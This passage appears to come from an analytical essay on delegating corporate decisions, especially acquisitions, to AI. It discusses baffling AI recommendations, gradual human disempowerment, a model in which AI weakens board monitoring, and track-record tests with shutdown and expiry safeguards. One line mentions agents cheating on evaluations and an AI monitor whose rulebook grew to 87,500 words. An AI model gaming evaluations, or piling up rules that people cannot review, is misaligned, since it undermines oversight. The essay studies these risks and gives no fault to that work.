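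People also copy one another, and companies share banks and consultants, so merger booms happened long before AI. AI makes this problem worse only if models are more alike than the advisers they replace. Spiro's comparison of forecasting errors suggests they are, but it covers older models. Human approval would help only if directors used information or reasoning that the models didn't share.

### Recommendations that nobody can follow

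In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake. The move, known as Move 37, turned out to be brilliant. In the essay *Move 37 in the Boardroom*, the pseudonymous newsletter author Liberty (2026) asks what will happen when AI makes similar moves in business. For example, a company might appear to overpay for computing equipment because its AI has spotted a shortage before anyone else.

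Liberty acknowledges that acquisitions are slow and hard to score, unlike a game of Go, which has a clear winner within hours. But if an AI has a good record, directors should take its recommendations seriously even when they find them baffling. Suppose that 80 of every 100 deals an AI recommends turn out well, and that directors are baffled by 30% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. They would then be baffled by 24 good deals and 18 bad ones, so 57% of the baffling deals would turn out well. If a good deal gains $40 million and a bad one loses $50 million, the average gain is $22 million across all the recommendations but only about $1.4 million across the baffling ones.

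In this example, the directors' confusion is useful evidence, but not enough to justify a refusal. If good and bad deals confused them equally often, their confusion would not help them tell the two apart. A board can estimate these rates of confusion only for decisions it makes often.

For a rare decision, the directors can ask the AI for predictions they can check soon. If it predicts a shortage, it should also be able to predict how prices or delivery times will change over the next six months. The company could buy a small stake first and the rest later if the predictions come true. It might pay more for the rest by waiting, but it would risk less money on reasoning that nobody understands.

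Langenbucher (2024) notes in *AI Judgment Rule(s)* that company law expects directors to use their own judgement, even if it is intuitive, and asks whether they may delegate to an AI they don't understand. Nobody can fully inspect a director's intuition either, so an AI's lack of transparency is not enough to rule out relying on it. But after *Van Gorkom*, directors who could defend a decision only by saying that the AI was usually right would be taking a legal risk.

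Liberty also observes that executives often hire consultants to justify what they already want to do. An AI known for giving excellent advice that people don't understand would be even more useful for this, because a chief executive could defend almost any bad deal by saying that others did not understand it yet.

### Losing influence through sensible choices

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control over their societies without any AI seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human work and cooperation. As AI replaces people, these institutions have less reason to respond to them. Each replacement can make sense to the people who choose it, and competition pressures those who hold back.

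Something similar could happen inside a company. Changhan Kim needed employees to carry out his plans at Krafton. If AI agents did that work, fewer people would know about such a plan or be able to object.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, Ferreira and Li (2026) model how AI could weaken a board through a series of reasonable responses. A chief executive who gets advice from AI needs the directors' advice less, and so has less reason to share information with them. The company makes the board less independent to encourage the chief executive to share more. That board then monitors less closely and dismisses chief executives less often. Directors' use of AI reduces some of the harm but does not restore monitoring to an efficient level. The model does not show that any of this has happened in practice.

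Competition could speed up the shift of decisions to AI. Romanova (2025), in *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods*, expects companies with effective AI management to grow more competitive and use their gains to improve their AI management further. This pressure is probably weaker for acquisitions than for pricing or customer service, where companies make decisions constantly, but it could still matter in a fast auction.

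People can also keep formal control over rules they no longer have time to read. Liberty describes an experiment by Ethan Mollick in which an AI tried to keep other agents from cheating on their evaluations. Within twelve days, its rulebook had reached 87,500 words.

Having less influence is not always bad for people. Shareholders of large companies gave up day-to-day control to managers long ago, and many have done well from it, but they kept the power to replace the board. The comparable safeguard with AI is the ability to take decisions back from the AI, which requires people who can still make them. A company could test this once a year by having staff handle a sample of decisions without the AI.

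### Authority earned by track record

As a middle course, a company could widen an AI's authority for one type of decision at a time, once its forecasts have been more accurate than people's on the same cases. The AI and the people would each record their forecasts before the outcome was known and without seeing the other's.

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and people are right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, a company needs about 300 cases to detect the difference reliably, by the same statistical standards as before. The table uses hypothetical numbers to show how long it might take to collect that many cases for different decisions.

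| Decision | Cases a year | Wait for each result | Time to get 300 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging risky contract clauses | 5,000 | 2 weeks | About 5 weeks |
| Forecasting quarterly sales of 50 products | 200 | 3 months | About 21 months |
| Choosing small software purchases | 60 | 1 year | About 6 years |
| Choosing large acquisitions | 2 | 3 years | About 153 years |

These time estimates are optimistic for the sales forecasts, because one recession could affect all 50 products. The company should also weigh mistakes by how much harm they do, since missing one ruinous clause can be worse than raising ten false alarms.

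When a new model arrives, the company has to repeat its tests. Testing is quick for contract review, because the company can give the new model old files and compare its answers with the known results. The files are private, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

Once the AI has authority, people should keep making their own forecasts for a random tenth of the cases. This keeps them in practice and shows whether the AI is still better. The board should decide in advance what would end the arrangement, such as two quarters in which the AI's mistakes cost more than people's. The AI's authority should also expire each year unless the board renews it, so that decisions return to people if nobody acts.

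Delaware's draft bill has some similar safeguards. Each test must end within 24 months, and applicants must confirm that they can shut down the AI agent. If an AIC has no AI manager, the owner has to run it until a new AI manager takes over.

One could object that this standard is unfair, since no human manager has to outperform a rival in 300 cases before getting any authority. A long trial also costs money if the AI is better. A company can reasonably accept weaker evidence for cheap decisions that are easy to reverse, but it should ask for more for expensive ones, because the same flaw could affect every decision the AI makes.

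### Why acquisitions would come late

Large acquisitions would be among the last decisions to qualify for handing over to an AI. They are too rare, and their results too hard to judge, to provide a useful record of how well the AI decides. They also involve more conflicts between owners, employees and communities than most other decisions. And a company could not undo a ruinous purchase by withdrawing the AI's authority afterward.

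A company that buys 100 small businesses a year could be an exception. It would have 300 results after about six years and might then let an AI approve purchases up to a fixed limit. But success with small deals would not show that the AI could handle a large one, with rival bidders, lenders and thousands of employees. Sellers could also learn which model the company uses and present their businesses to suit it, so the AI's record could get worse even if the model stayed the same.

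If AI systems are already better at choosing acquisitions, companies that rely on human judgement while waiting for proof will make worse deals. A board can reduce these losses and keep its right to decide by giving the AI's advice more weight and requiring stronger reasons to reject it.
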